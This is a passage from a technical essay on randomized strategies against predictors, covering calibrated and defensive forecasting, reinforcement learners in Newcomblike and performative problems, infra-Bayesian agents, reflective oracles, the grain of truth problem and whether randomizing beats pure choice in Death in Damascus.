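5. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games, she then has a single randomized strategy that does as well against *every* adversary, without knowing its probabilities.

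In general, the error is at most a constant times *T*^(2/3). Dai and Fishelson have lowered the exponent to about 0.663, and Dagan and colleagues have proved that it can't go below 0.543. But *Calibeating* (2022) notes that the minimax argument proves a strategy exists without constructing it.

One way to construct it is to randomize between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose it has rained on 6 more days than it should have among the days when she said 40%, and on 3 fewer among the days when she said 50%. She now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the surplus and the shortfall balance (1/3 × 6 = 2/3 × 3).

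The sum of the squares of the two errors is now 36 + 9 = 45. It rises by 0.69 on average if it rains and by 0.62 if it stays dry, so the adversary's choice makes little difference. But an adversary who heard the forecast first could make it rain after "40%" and stay dry after "50%". The average rise would then be 4.69, and the rises would get larger as the errors grew. Whenever no forecast has an error of exactly zero, the forecaster can find two neighbouring forecasts whose errors have opposite signs, because there can't be too few rainy days after a forecast of 0% or too many after a forecast of 100%.

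The forecaster needs only a tiny amount of randomness. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proves that the possible forecasts can be as close together as we like. She might toss a coin to choose between 49.99% and 50.01%. That difference is too small to affect plans for a picnic, and it matters only because the standard counts the two forecasts separately.

### Forecasting without a coin

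Foster and Hart remove the need for randomness by using a different standard, smooth calibration, which combines the records of nearby forecasts and gives less weight to those further apart. One multiplies each day's error by a function *f* of the forecast and adds up the results. The function must stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than the forecast itself. The smooth calibration error is the largest total that any such *f* produces.

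Suppose the forecaster says 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days, and the adversary still makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%. Her error over 10,000 days is 5,001 by the original standard. It is at most about 0.5 by the smooth standard, because *f* is nearly the same for the two forecasts and the errors nearly cancel. Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic procedure achieves smooth calibration against every adversary, including one that hears each forecast before choosing the weather.

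Defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005, is a simple way to do this. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, explain the method. Before each forecast, the forecaster calculates a function *S*(*p*) that adds up her past errors, counting those made at forecasts similar to *p* more heavily. It is positive if it has rained too often after such forecasts and negative if it has rained too seldom. Then:

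- If *S*(1) is zero or more, she forecasts 100%.
- Otherwise, if *S*(0) is zero or less, she forecasts 0%.
- Otherwise *S*, which is continuous, must equal zero somewhere in between, and she forecasts that value.

Let *y* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. In all three cases, (*y* − *p*)*S*(*p*) is zero or less for both values of *y*. This product is the part of the new error that would reinforce the old ones. Because it is never positive, the squared total grows by at most a fixed amount each day, so the total grows no faster than √*T*. Hearing the forecast doesn't help the adversary. Perdomo and Recht give a bound of √(2*T*) for smooth calibration, but their inequality yields √(8*T*/3), or about 163 over 10,000 days.

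The randomized method is closely related. In the example with a surplus of 6 at 40% and a shortfall of 3 at 50%, a straight line between the two records crosses zero at 46.7%, which is also the average of her randomized forecast. By the smooth standard, she could announce 46.7%. By the original standard, she has to round it at random to 40% or 50%. The adversary may know the 46.7%, and therefore the odds of each rounding, but not the result, so it can't tell which record the day will count towards. Vovk obtains randomized forecasts from deterministic ones in the same way, by first blurring a discontinuous test until it is continuous.

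Under the smoother standard, randomizing can reduce the error by at most a constant factor. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that an adversary can force an expected error of at least 9√*T*/155 on any forecaster, randomized or not. This is only 5.8 over 10,000 days, well short of 163, but both figures grow with √*T*. Randomizing helps more under the original standard, where it replaces an error that grows with every round with one that becomes negligible per round.

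A similar standard measures the total distance the forecasts would have to move to become exactly calibrated. The alternating forecasts would have to move only 0.01 percentage points a day to reach 50%. Over 10,000 days, that adds up to 100 percentage points, or 1 when forecasts are written as probabilities from 0 to 1. The deterministic method in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (2024) guarantees a total of at most 201 over the same period.

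The smoother standards ignore small differences between forecasts, even when those differences are informative. In another of Foster and Hart's examples, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. The forecasts are smoothly calibrated because it rains on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%. But anyone who noticed the 0.02-point difference would know far more about the weather than the forecasts were meant to convey.

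Whether this matters depends on what the forecasts are for. Perdomo and Recht also use defensive forecasting to choose actions, by taking whatever action would be best if the forecast were the true probability. The regret is at most 2√(2*T*), or 283 over 10,000 rounds, if the losses are between 0 and 1. The forecaster doesn't need a coin as long as the difference between the chosen action's loss if it rains and its loss if it doesn't varies continuously with the forecast. A yes-or-no guess violates this condition because the best guess switches abruptly at 50%. The adversary can exploit the switch to make the forecaster commit 10,000 errors again.

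The forecaster wouldn't need the coin if she could divide each guess, putting, say, 50.6% of a stake on "yes" and 49.4% on "no", and losing whatever she put on the wrong answer. If she split each stake using the probabilities from exponential weights, her loss would be certain and would exactly equal the randomizing forecaster's average loss. She would lose at most 5,059 stakes in total, even if the adversary saw how she had divided each one. The man in Damascus has to choose one city, so he needs the coin.

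## Whether a learning program finds the right odds

So far the agent has known how the predictor works. Many computer programs learn by trial and error, repeating what has worked well, and they may meet a predictor without having any model of one. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a company runs a test in which each car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so careful driving may well do better in the test. But once the whole fleet always drives carefully, people learn that they can cut these cars off, and journeys take longer than on the careful days of the test.

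Bell and colleagues call such situations Newcomblike decision processes. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the learner's action. In a Newcomblike decision process, both can also depend directly on the learner's policy, which is its odds of taking each action in each state. Death in Damascus fits this model if the man faces it every day and Death draws each forecast from the man's odds for that day.

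### Why a learner can settle only on ratifiable odds

The programs that Bell and colleagues study are value-based, which means they keep a running estimate of what each action pays. Two common rules turn the estimates into odds:

- An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise tries another action at random.
- A softmax learner takes each action with probability proportional to e^(*Q*/β), where *Q* is the action's estimate and β is a number called the temperature. A high temperature makes the odds nearly even, and a temperature near zero makes the learner almost always take the action that looks best.

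Designers usually lower ε or β over time, so that the learner explores at first and later exploits what it has found.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's odds converge, they converge to ratifiable odds. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually takes only actions with the highest or nearly highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its odds converge. If the odds converged while the learner was still taking an action with a lower value than another, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference. The learner would then move away from the worse action, which contradicts the assumption that its odds had converged.

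Each estimate measures an action's reward at the learner's current odds, so the learner compares actions with the forecast held fixed, much as a follower of CDT does. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and taking both boxes adds 5. Two-boxing always looks better by 5, so a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on two-boxing. It then gets 5, although one-boxing would get it 10. A learner that stops exploring might settle on one-boxing, because it may not discover that two-boxing yields more at its current odds.

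An epsilon-greedy learner can't settle in the original Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable odds are 50–50 and this learner always favours one city, more heavily as ε shrinks. It goes mostly to one city until that city's estimated payoff falls below the other's, then switches. Even if it spends half its days in each city over the years, that doesn't protect it from a Death that reads its current odds. With ε at 1%, its expected payoff is 20 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.2, compared with 5 for a fair coin.

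### Softmax learners in the unequal cities

A softmax learner can use intermediate odds, so it may find the 2/3 mixture for the two unequal cities. To go to Aleppo twice as often as to Damascus, its estimate for Aleppo must exceed its estimate for Damascus by β ln 2, or about 0.07 at a temperature of 0.1. If it goes to Aleppo too often, Aleppo's payoff falls and Damascus's rises, which pushes the odds back.

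Bell and colleagues tested this with a temperature of *n*^(−α) after *n* rounds, so a larger α means faster cooling. For each α, they did at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds. They counted a run as successful if the program's final estimate of Aleppo's value was at least 5.5. Aleppo is worth 6.67 at the ratifiable odds, but only 5 to a learner that always goes there. The learners reliably succeeded if cooling was slow enough.

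The graph of success rates has a kink at α = 0.5, which Bell and colleagues confirmed with 510,000 runs at each of several nearby settings. A likely reason is that the random error in an average of *n* payoffs shrinks roughly as *n*^(−0.5). If the temperature falls faster than that, small errors can make the program choose one city almost every time. At α = 1, the temperature after 5,000 rounds is 0.0002, and a difference of 0.001 between the estimates makes one city about 150 times as likely as the other.

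### Problems in which learners never settle

Slow cooling doesn't always work. Ratifiable odds exist whenever payoffs vary continuously with the odds, but Bell and colleagues constructed a continuous problem, the Repellor Problem, in which softmax learners move away from them. It has three actions arranged in a cycle. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of action *i*, that action pays on average

*p*ᵢ₊₁ + 8,788 *p*ᵢ (*p*₁ − ¼)(*p*₂ − ¼)(*p*₃ − ¼),

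where the second term counts only if every probability is at least ¼. The only ratifiable odds are one third each, which yield about 2.03 a round.

Near those odds, the second term gives the largest payoff to whichever action is already most likely. At odds of 35%, 33% and 32%, the actions pay 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92, so the learner favours the first action even more and drifts further from even odds. Once any probability falls below ¼, the second term disappears, and each action pays only the probability of the next one in the cycle. A learner that mostly takes action 1 then does better with action 3, then action 2, then action 1 again. In this region it never averages more than a third of a point a round. Bell and colleagues prove that the odds almost surely never converge, even for a softmax learner that cools slowly, as long as it keeps exploring and updates all its estimates at the same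 rate.

They suspect the same of a simpler game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, but haven't proved it. The opponent chooses its moves with the same odds as the learner, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Five softmax runs with slow cooling supported the conjecture. In five epsilon-greedy runs with ε at 1%, the learner kept switching its favourite move, in cycles that grew longer. The cycles lengthen because the learner's estimates are averages over the whole past, and a longer record takes longer to overturn.

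Failing to converge is actually fortunate in this game. The only ratifiable odds are again one third each, and they are the worst possible odds:

| Odds | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One third each | −3 |
| 99% on one move, 0.5% on each other | −0.09 |
| Always the same move | 0 |

Someone who always plays rock draws every game, because the opponent also plays rock. This policy isn't ratifiable, since paper would beat the opponent's rock, but no other policy scores higher. The epsilon-greedy learner is in the second row whenever it has a clear favourite, so cycling reduces its reward very little, whereas in Death in Damascus cycling loses it nearly all the reward it could get.

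### Settling on bad odds

A learner can also converge smoothly to a terrible policy. In Bell and colleagues' example that penalizes being predictable, the best policy is to take the first action with probability 101/200, but the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time.

The first action's constant advantage of 1 determines what a softmax learner does once its estimates have caught up with its odds:

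| Temperature | Chance of the first action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.5% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 73.1% | −4.61 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | −24.00 |

At a temperature of 50, the learner happens to have almost exactly the best odds. As the temperature falls, it responds more strongly to the difference between the actions and loses more and more. Its estimates for both actions fall, but nothing in them shows that its own odds are the cause.

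### Stable policies and optimal policies

Bell and colleagues published these results in 2021. Much of the later work uses "performative" for a policy or forecast that changes what it is measured against. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) defines a policy as stable if it is the best response to the environment it produces, and optimal if it earns the most once the environment has responded. In a problem with one state, the stable policies are the ratifiable odds and the optimal policy is the best advance policy.

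Their own one-state example has two actions. If the learner takes the first with probability θ, that action yields ½ − εθ and the second yields ½ + εθ, where ε is now a small positive number. The stable policy never takes the first action and yields ½. Taking the first action a quarter of the time yields ½ + ε/8 on average, because the second action then yields more on the other three quarters of occasions.

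Mandal and colleagues study repeated retraining, in which a designer deploys a policy, observes the resulting environment, finds the best policy for that environment, and deploys it. They prove that a version of this converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and weakly enough relative to a term added to the learner's objective. This term discourages the learner from concentrating on a few actions.

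Death responds too strongly for plain retraining to settle, so the man would go back and forth between the cities. A forecaster has the same problem if the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is ½ or less, and 0 otherwise. No single forecast is stable, and a forecaster who retrains on only the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong every time.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents a method that requires no assumption about how the environment responds. The forecaster runs any deterministic algorithm whose regret per round shrinks to zero against an adversary that sees each forecast. It saves every model the algorithm produces, then deploys one at random. On average, no fixed alternative would have done better on the data these models generate by more than the regret per round. In the example, retraining on the *whole*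 record produces forecasts close to ½, with a squared error of about ¼ instead of 1.

According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a single stable model can replace the mixture if similar predictions lead to similar data and the objective is mathematically well behaved.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that this solution only partly carries over to problems with several states. The learner draws a policy at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no other policy would have done better in the same environments. Local stability is weaker. It weights possible improvements by how often the learner reaches each state, so it gives little weight to a mistake in a state the learner rarely reaches, even if a different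 policy would reach that state often. Mandal proves that a learner can always approach local stability, but gives an example in which every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

Stable odds can still be bad. In the 101/200 example, a learner whose regret per round vanishes must eventually take the first action almost every time, since that action would have yielded 1 more in every round. It therefore averages close to −24 in the long run.

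### Learning what a whole policy pays

In 2021 Bell and colleagues suggested that a program might learn the expected payoff of each policy instead of each action. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) uses a related method. The program tests slightly altered versions of its policy, each in the environment that version produces, and shifts its policy towards those that do better.

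This works well in the 101/200 example. A program with odds of 60% could test 59% and 61%, which yield −0.22 and −0.60 on average, and would lower its odds. At 50.5%, it could test 50% and 51%, which both yield 0.50, and would keep its odds the same.

Chen and Huang prove that their method gets as close as desired to the optimal policy in a reasonable number of trials. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and the learner to visit every state often enough. The learner must also receive a bonus for randomizing, large enough to outweigh the environment's response. I think the bonus is a serious limitation for our purposes, because it changes which odds are best.

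Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, instead calculate the direction of improvement by adding terms for how the rewards and the environment shift with the policy. In their experiments, the method earned much more reward than two methods that seek stable policies. However, the theoretical guarantee is loose, because in their main worked case it allows an error of at least 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts each later round. An error of that size equals the discounted total of receiving a reward of 1 in every round.

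### An agent that ranks policies by their worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision and learning for agents that can't describe their world exactly. An infra-Bayesian agent may hold several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it values each policy by its lowest expected payoff across them. In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented what they describe as the first working implementation, for problems with one state, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

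The program considers a finite list of policies, which may include mixed strategies as well as pure choices. It finds each policy's worst-case value and draws an action from the best one. The list may omit the exact odds, but the loss can be small. In the unequal cities, a program that could choose only multiples of 10% would go to Aleppo 70% of the time and average 6.65 instead of 6.67.

Aryal and colleagues give detailed results for Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque box if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor reads the agent's odds, but its accuracy may be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The program one-boxed when the accuracy was above 55% and two-boxed when it was below, which is optimal. It didn't need to randomize, because the average payoff is linear in the odds, so a pure choice is always among the best policies. Aryal and colleagues also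 report optimal play in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the game where two copies each pick A or B, but give no figures.

The program didn't learn to play Newcomb's problem, because it received the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. Its worst-case rule probably didn't matter either. An agent given the exact problem has only one hypothesis, so its worst-case expected payoff is the same as its ordinary expected payoff. The program succeeded because it evaluated whole policies and included the predictor's response.

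The worst-case rule would matter if the man in Damascus didn't know how Death makes its forecast. If Death might be any of the three predictors we considered for the unequal cities, the rule would select the 2/3 mixture.

Aryal and colleagues tested the rule itself on problems without a predictor. In one, the more rewarding of two actions sometimes carried a small risk of losing 1,000. An ordinary Bayesian program assumed that 1% of worlds had this trap. When 99% did, it incurred the loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian program. When 1% of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian program's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian program with the correct assumption.

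The theory goes further than the implementation. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* covers agents that repeatedly face several versions of Newcomb's problem, and gives a sufficient condition for the theory to approximate the optimal decision.

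## Machines that predict one another

So far, the predictor has usually forecast the agent without having to account for the agent forecasting it. Suppose instead that both are programs, each has the other's source code, and each is designed to respond to what the other will do. The diagonal argument then shows that at least one of them cannot predict the other exactly.

Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, gives the example of a trading program and a program that sets prices. For any deterministic trader, someone can write a price program that runs the trader's code and always moves the price against it. Conversely, for any price program whose price always moves, someone can write a trader that runs its code and profits at every step.

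A trader that always predicts the market correctly can't face a market that always predicts the trader's bet and moves against it. Let *a* be +1 if the trader bets on a rise and −1 if it bets on a fall, and let *d* be +1 or −1 for the price's actual move. The trader needs *a* = *d* and the market needs *d* = −*a*, but both can't hold. If each is a program that begins by simulating the other, the simulated copies do the same, and neither program ever acts. A time limit would end the regress, but at least one program could then no longer predict the other exactly.

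More computing power doesn't help machines predict one another. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that a program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs with the same oracle.

### An oracle that may answer at random

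Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a different imaginary device, the reflective oracle. Each question to the oracle consists of a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a threshold *p*.

- If the program outputs 1 with probability above *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is below *p*, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, at random, with any odds.

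The program in the question can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Every consultation uses fresh randomness, so the same question may get different answers.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above ½, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

1. If *x* is below ½, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so *x* would have to be 1.
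2. If *x* is above ½, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so *x* would have to be 0.
3. If *x* is exactly ½, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. This is the threshold, so the oracle may answer at random, and nothing is inconsistent.

The only consistent oracle therefore answers this question by flipping a fair coin. If the threshold is 70% instead, the oracle must answer 1 in 30% of cases, and the program outputs 1 in the other 70%.

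If a program does what the oracle forecasts, instead of the opposite, the oracle can answer consistently in three ways at a threshold of ½: always 1, always 0, or by flipping a fair coin. So there is more than one reflective oracle.

### Why such oracles exist

For a limited set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues turn the search for an oracle into a game. Each question has a player who chooses the answer. A player who answers 0 receives the threshold as a payoff, and one who answers 1 receives the probability that the program outputs 1. A player who maximizes this payoff follows the oracle's rule, which is to answer 1 when the probability is above the threshold, answer 0 when it is below, and possibly randomize when the two are equal.

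The program's behaviour may depend on the player's own answer, so the game needs extra players. One copies the first player's odds, and another keeps the copy accurate by playing a variant of matching pennies against the copier. For a program that does the opposite of the answer it receives, the game needs three players. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and the players' odds in that equilibrium give the oracle's odds.

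Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to cover all possible questions at once. A reflective oracle meets the theorem's conditions because it can randomize with any probability at the threshold, whereas a deterministic oracle would have to jump from 0 to 1 there.

### From causal reasoning to equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues then build agents that follow CDT. An agent choosing between actions 0 and 1 needs to know which would pay more if everything else stayed the same. It can't find out by simulating the other agents, because they may be simulating it. Instead, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

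½ × (1 + payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0).

This value is above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher payoff. The agent asks the oracle whether the value is above ½, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and the other action if it is no. If the two actions have equal payoffs, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the agent's choice random even though the agent has no source of randomness of its own.

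To apply this to the two unequal cities, we divide the man's payoffs by 10 and suppose Death gets 1 for being in the same city as the man and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that the man goes to Aleppo and *q* the probability that Death does.

- Aleppo is worth 1 − *q*/2 to the man and Damascus is worth *q*, so he prefers Aleppo if *q* is below 2/3.
- Aleppo is worth *p* to Death and Damascus is worth 1 − *p*, so Death prefers Aleppo if *p* is above ½.
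- If *q* were below 2/3, the man would always go to Aleppo, so Death would too, and *q* would be 1. If *q* were above 2/3, both would always choose Damascus, and *q* would be 0. So *q* is exactly 2/3.
- Death mixes only if the cities are equally good for it, so *p* is ½.

The man averages 6.67 on the original scale. Death's two-thirds probability is the same tie-breaking rule that made a fair coin ratifiable when Death forecasts the likelier city. The rule looked arbitrary in that case, but consistency requires it when the man and Death both consult a reflective oracle.

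Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' odds form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers the agents' questions according to its rule. They also prove that every equilibrium of the game arises from some reflective oracle. For example, in the earlier game where two copies each pick A or B, each of the three equilibria arises from a different oracle.

### The grain of truth problem

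These agents know one another's programs. Learning to predict other agents from experience is harder. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each policy its opponent might be following. As it plays, it updates these probabilities and chooses the best response to what it expects. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such learners come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game if each prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some probability to what the others actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that includes the best responses of learners who expect opponents from that class.

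Small classes of policies that contain a learner's best response are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the game repeats and the class contains every policy of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until the other player defects, then defect forever". A learner's best response then always has this form too. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property.

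Learning usually fails for larger classes because the learner has to be more powerful than anything in the class. The same problem recurs with a stronger deterministic oracle. According to Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, the best predictor for programs with such an oracle can't be computed with that oracle, and a stronger oracle also enlarges the class to be predicted.

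A reflective oracle closes the gap:

1. Take every program that can toss coins and consult the oracle. Some may run forever without choosing an action, but the oracle's answers assign the missing probability, so each program defines a complete policy.
2. Mix these policies, giving each some weight. A program with the oracle can carry out a mixture that covers them all, so that mixture is also in the class.
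3. Find the best response to the mixture by asking the oracle which action is worth more. This also requires only the oracle, so the best response is in the class.

The third step can't rely on calculating each action's value to high precision, because no finite calculation can confirm an exact tie. The oracle breaks ties without having to detect them.

### What each solution proves

| Result | What the players know | How they choose | Outcome |
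|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues | The game and one another's policies | Best response | Nash equilibrium from the start |
| Leike and colleagues | Neither the game nor the policies | Thompson sampling | Each is eventually very likely to be playing almost a best response |
| Wyeth and colleagues | Their own payoffs in a repeated game, and all past actions | Bayesian best response | Play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium |

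The second result covers any computable game, including one that never repeats. In Thompson sampling, a player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally under that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. This makes the player explore, which a pure Bayesian may never do. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies, neither of whom knows the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. If each is convinced that any departure from its routine would probably end all future reward, neither experiments, and one player wins two-thirds of the rounds and the other one-third forever.

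The third result comes from *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper. It concludes that the earlier paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, supplies the missing proof, and extends the construction to games with more than two actions. In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time. These players are Bayesians with no reason of their own to randomize, and the oracle supplies the randomness when the two sides have equal expected payoffs.

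Both papers use a limit-computable oracle, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge on the right answer, but nobody can generally tell how close the current one is. Leike and colleagues' program searches for answers to the first *k* questions, in multiples of 2^−*k*, that no *k*-step run of the programs contradicts. It then adds another question and increases the precision, backtracking whenever no extension works. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so it eventually settles. Wyeth and colleagues place the resulting class of environments strictly between the computable and the limit-computable ones.

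Kusum tests a predictor from this class on a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it and an adversary chooses the rest. Ordinary Solomonoff induction, which mixes the forecasts of all programs and favours short ones, can fail to learn this rule if the adversary bases its choices on those mixed forecasts, though a rescaled version does learn it. Kusum proves that the reflective version assigns the repeated bits probabilities that approach 1. The reflective version is also calibrated on every sequence, by a standard that weights forecasts continuously, as smooth calibration does.

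### Why earlier impossibility results do not apply

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in a broad range of repeated games, no class of policies can meet four conditions at once. The first three are that players learn to predict each other, each player has a nearly best response in the class, and simple changes to a policy do not take it outside the class. The fourth, purity, requires that for every randomized policy, the class contain a deterministic one that takes only actions that the randomized policy chooses with at least some minimum probability.

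The reflective class meets the first three conditions but not purity, by another diagonal argument. If all programs are numbered, a contrarian policy can query the oracle in round *t* for program *t*'s action and then do the opposite. Any deterministic policy in the class has a number, say 50, and in round 50 the contrarian policy takes an action that policy 50 never takes in that round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young obtained a different impossibility result in 2001 by adding a small random real number to each payoff. In matching pennies, heads and tails then almost never have exactly equal expected payoffs, so rational players don't randomize, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They also say the oracle can adjust how it completes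 programs that never halt, which can shift the players' beliefs enough to make the expected payoffs equal. Requiring a countable class is a substantial restriction, since it excludes nearly all the payoffs that Foster and Young's method would produce.

The solutions also assume that all players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative oracle that answers questions about one shared predictor. This oracle doesn't have to invent outputs for programs that never halt, but all agents must start with the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The agents also predict their own actions and treat them as evidence about similar agents, so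 they reason as EDT recommends and can cooperate with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What the programs must not foresee

A reflective oracle avoids contradiction only if programs can't calculate how it will answer. Leike and colleagues show this by supposing that a program could estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether that program outputs 1 more than half the time. The program outputs 0 if its estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Its output is deterministic, so the oracle must answer either 0 or 1 with certainty, and an estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to tell which. The program then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which contradicts the requirement that the oracle answer correctly.

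A program can't avoid this by asking the oracle many times. If it asks 101 times and does the opposite of the majority answer, the oracle can still answer each question with a fair coin flip, because the majority is then equally likely to go either way. The program can also run the search that approximates the oracle, stop after a million steps, and do the opposite of the result, but this only means that the approximation at that step was wrong about this program.

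A program can estimate another program's odds as closely as it likes by varying the threshold, but it can't learn what that program will output next. A reflective oracle is therefore an odds-reading predictor that every program can consult. The oracle must use fresh randomness for each answer. If it tossed its coin once for each question and gave everyone the same result, Death could ask the man's question, learn which city he was about to choose, and wait for him there.

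## Is randomizing a principled answer?

When Death can't foresee how the coin will land, tossing a fair coin to pick a city is worth 5 to the man, while choosing either city directly is worth 0. But according to a standard argument in decision theory, tossing a coin between two acts can never be worth more than the better act. The argument is valid, so one of its premises must be false in this case.

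### The averaging argument

Suppose an agent assigns probability *p*(*s*) to each state of the world *s* and gets utility *U*(*a*, *s*) from taking act *a* in that state. Let δ(*a*) be the probability that she takes act *a*.

1. If she takes *a* for certain, she expects *V*(*a*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*).
2. If she randomizes, she expects Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₐ δ(*a*) *U*(*a*, *s*).
3. Adding up in the other order turns this into Σₐ δ(*a*) *V*(*a*), which is the average of the pure choices' values, weighted by her odds.
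4. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some pure choice is worth at least as much as the mixture.

The second step uses the same *p*(*s*) as the first. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, explains that this assumes an act is worth the same whether the agent chose it outright or a chance device selected it. That assumption fails in Death in Damascus. A man who decides on Aleppo finds Death there, but a man whose coin sends him to Aleppo finds Death there only half the time. Going to Aleppo is therefore worth 0 if he decides on it and 5 if the coin selects it. The same values apply to Damascus, so the expected value of using the coin is 5.

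CDT uses the same probabilities for where Death will be when it compares the man's options, so the argument applies to it, and a follower of CDT never strictly prefers the coin, even when it is free. Followers of EDT and FDT let those probabilities vary with the option, so the argument doesn't apply to them. The argument can't settle the dispute over the coin, because its key premise, that the probabilities are the same for every option, is what the theories disagree about.

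### Does the gain come only from hiding the bits?

Yudkowsky made a broader case against randomness in two blog posts. *Worse Than Random* (2008) describes a lock with 160,000 combinations. A program that repeatedly enters 0-0-0-0 will probably never open it. Entering random combinations works better, and takes 160,000 tries on average. But going through the combinations in order takes only about 80,000. Random guessing beats the first program because that program does worse than chance, and anyone who understands why can use that knowledge to write a better program without randomness. Yudkowsky allows exceptions when an opponent is trying to predict you and when using the knowledge would take too much computing.

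The second post, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), considers a harder case, an algorithm related to exponential weights. A forecaster gets yes-or-no predictions from *n* experts and halves an expert's weight each time that expert is wrong. If the best expert makes *m* mistakes, a forecaster who always sides with the weighted majority makes at most 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*). If the forecaster instead picks each answer with probability equal to its share of the weight, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*. With 16 experts and *m* = 100, these bounds are about 251 and 144, so randomizing seems to help a great deal.

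In Yudkowsky's test, the random bits are recorded in advance and the adversary gets a copy. The forecaster makes exactly the same guesses as before, but the better guarantee no longer holds. So the guarantee came from assuming that the adversary can read everything in the forecaster's mind except the bits, not from better guessing.

Randomizing can even hurt a forecaster when nobody is trying to make her wrong. If 70% of the cards in a random mix are blue, always guessing blue is wrong 30% of the time, while guessing blue 70% of the time is wrong 42% of the time. A reader who simulated experts with independent errors found that the randomized forecaster did worse on average.

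The same test applies to the man in Damascus. If Death has a copy of his random bits, the 5 becomes 0. Yudkowsky accepts that you should randomize at rock-paper-scissors against someone smarter who knows your method, but on this view the coin only limits the damage that the opponent's intelligence can do. That is true, but the man in Damascus can't do anything more than limit the damage.

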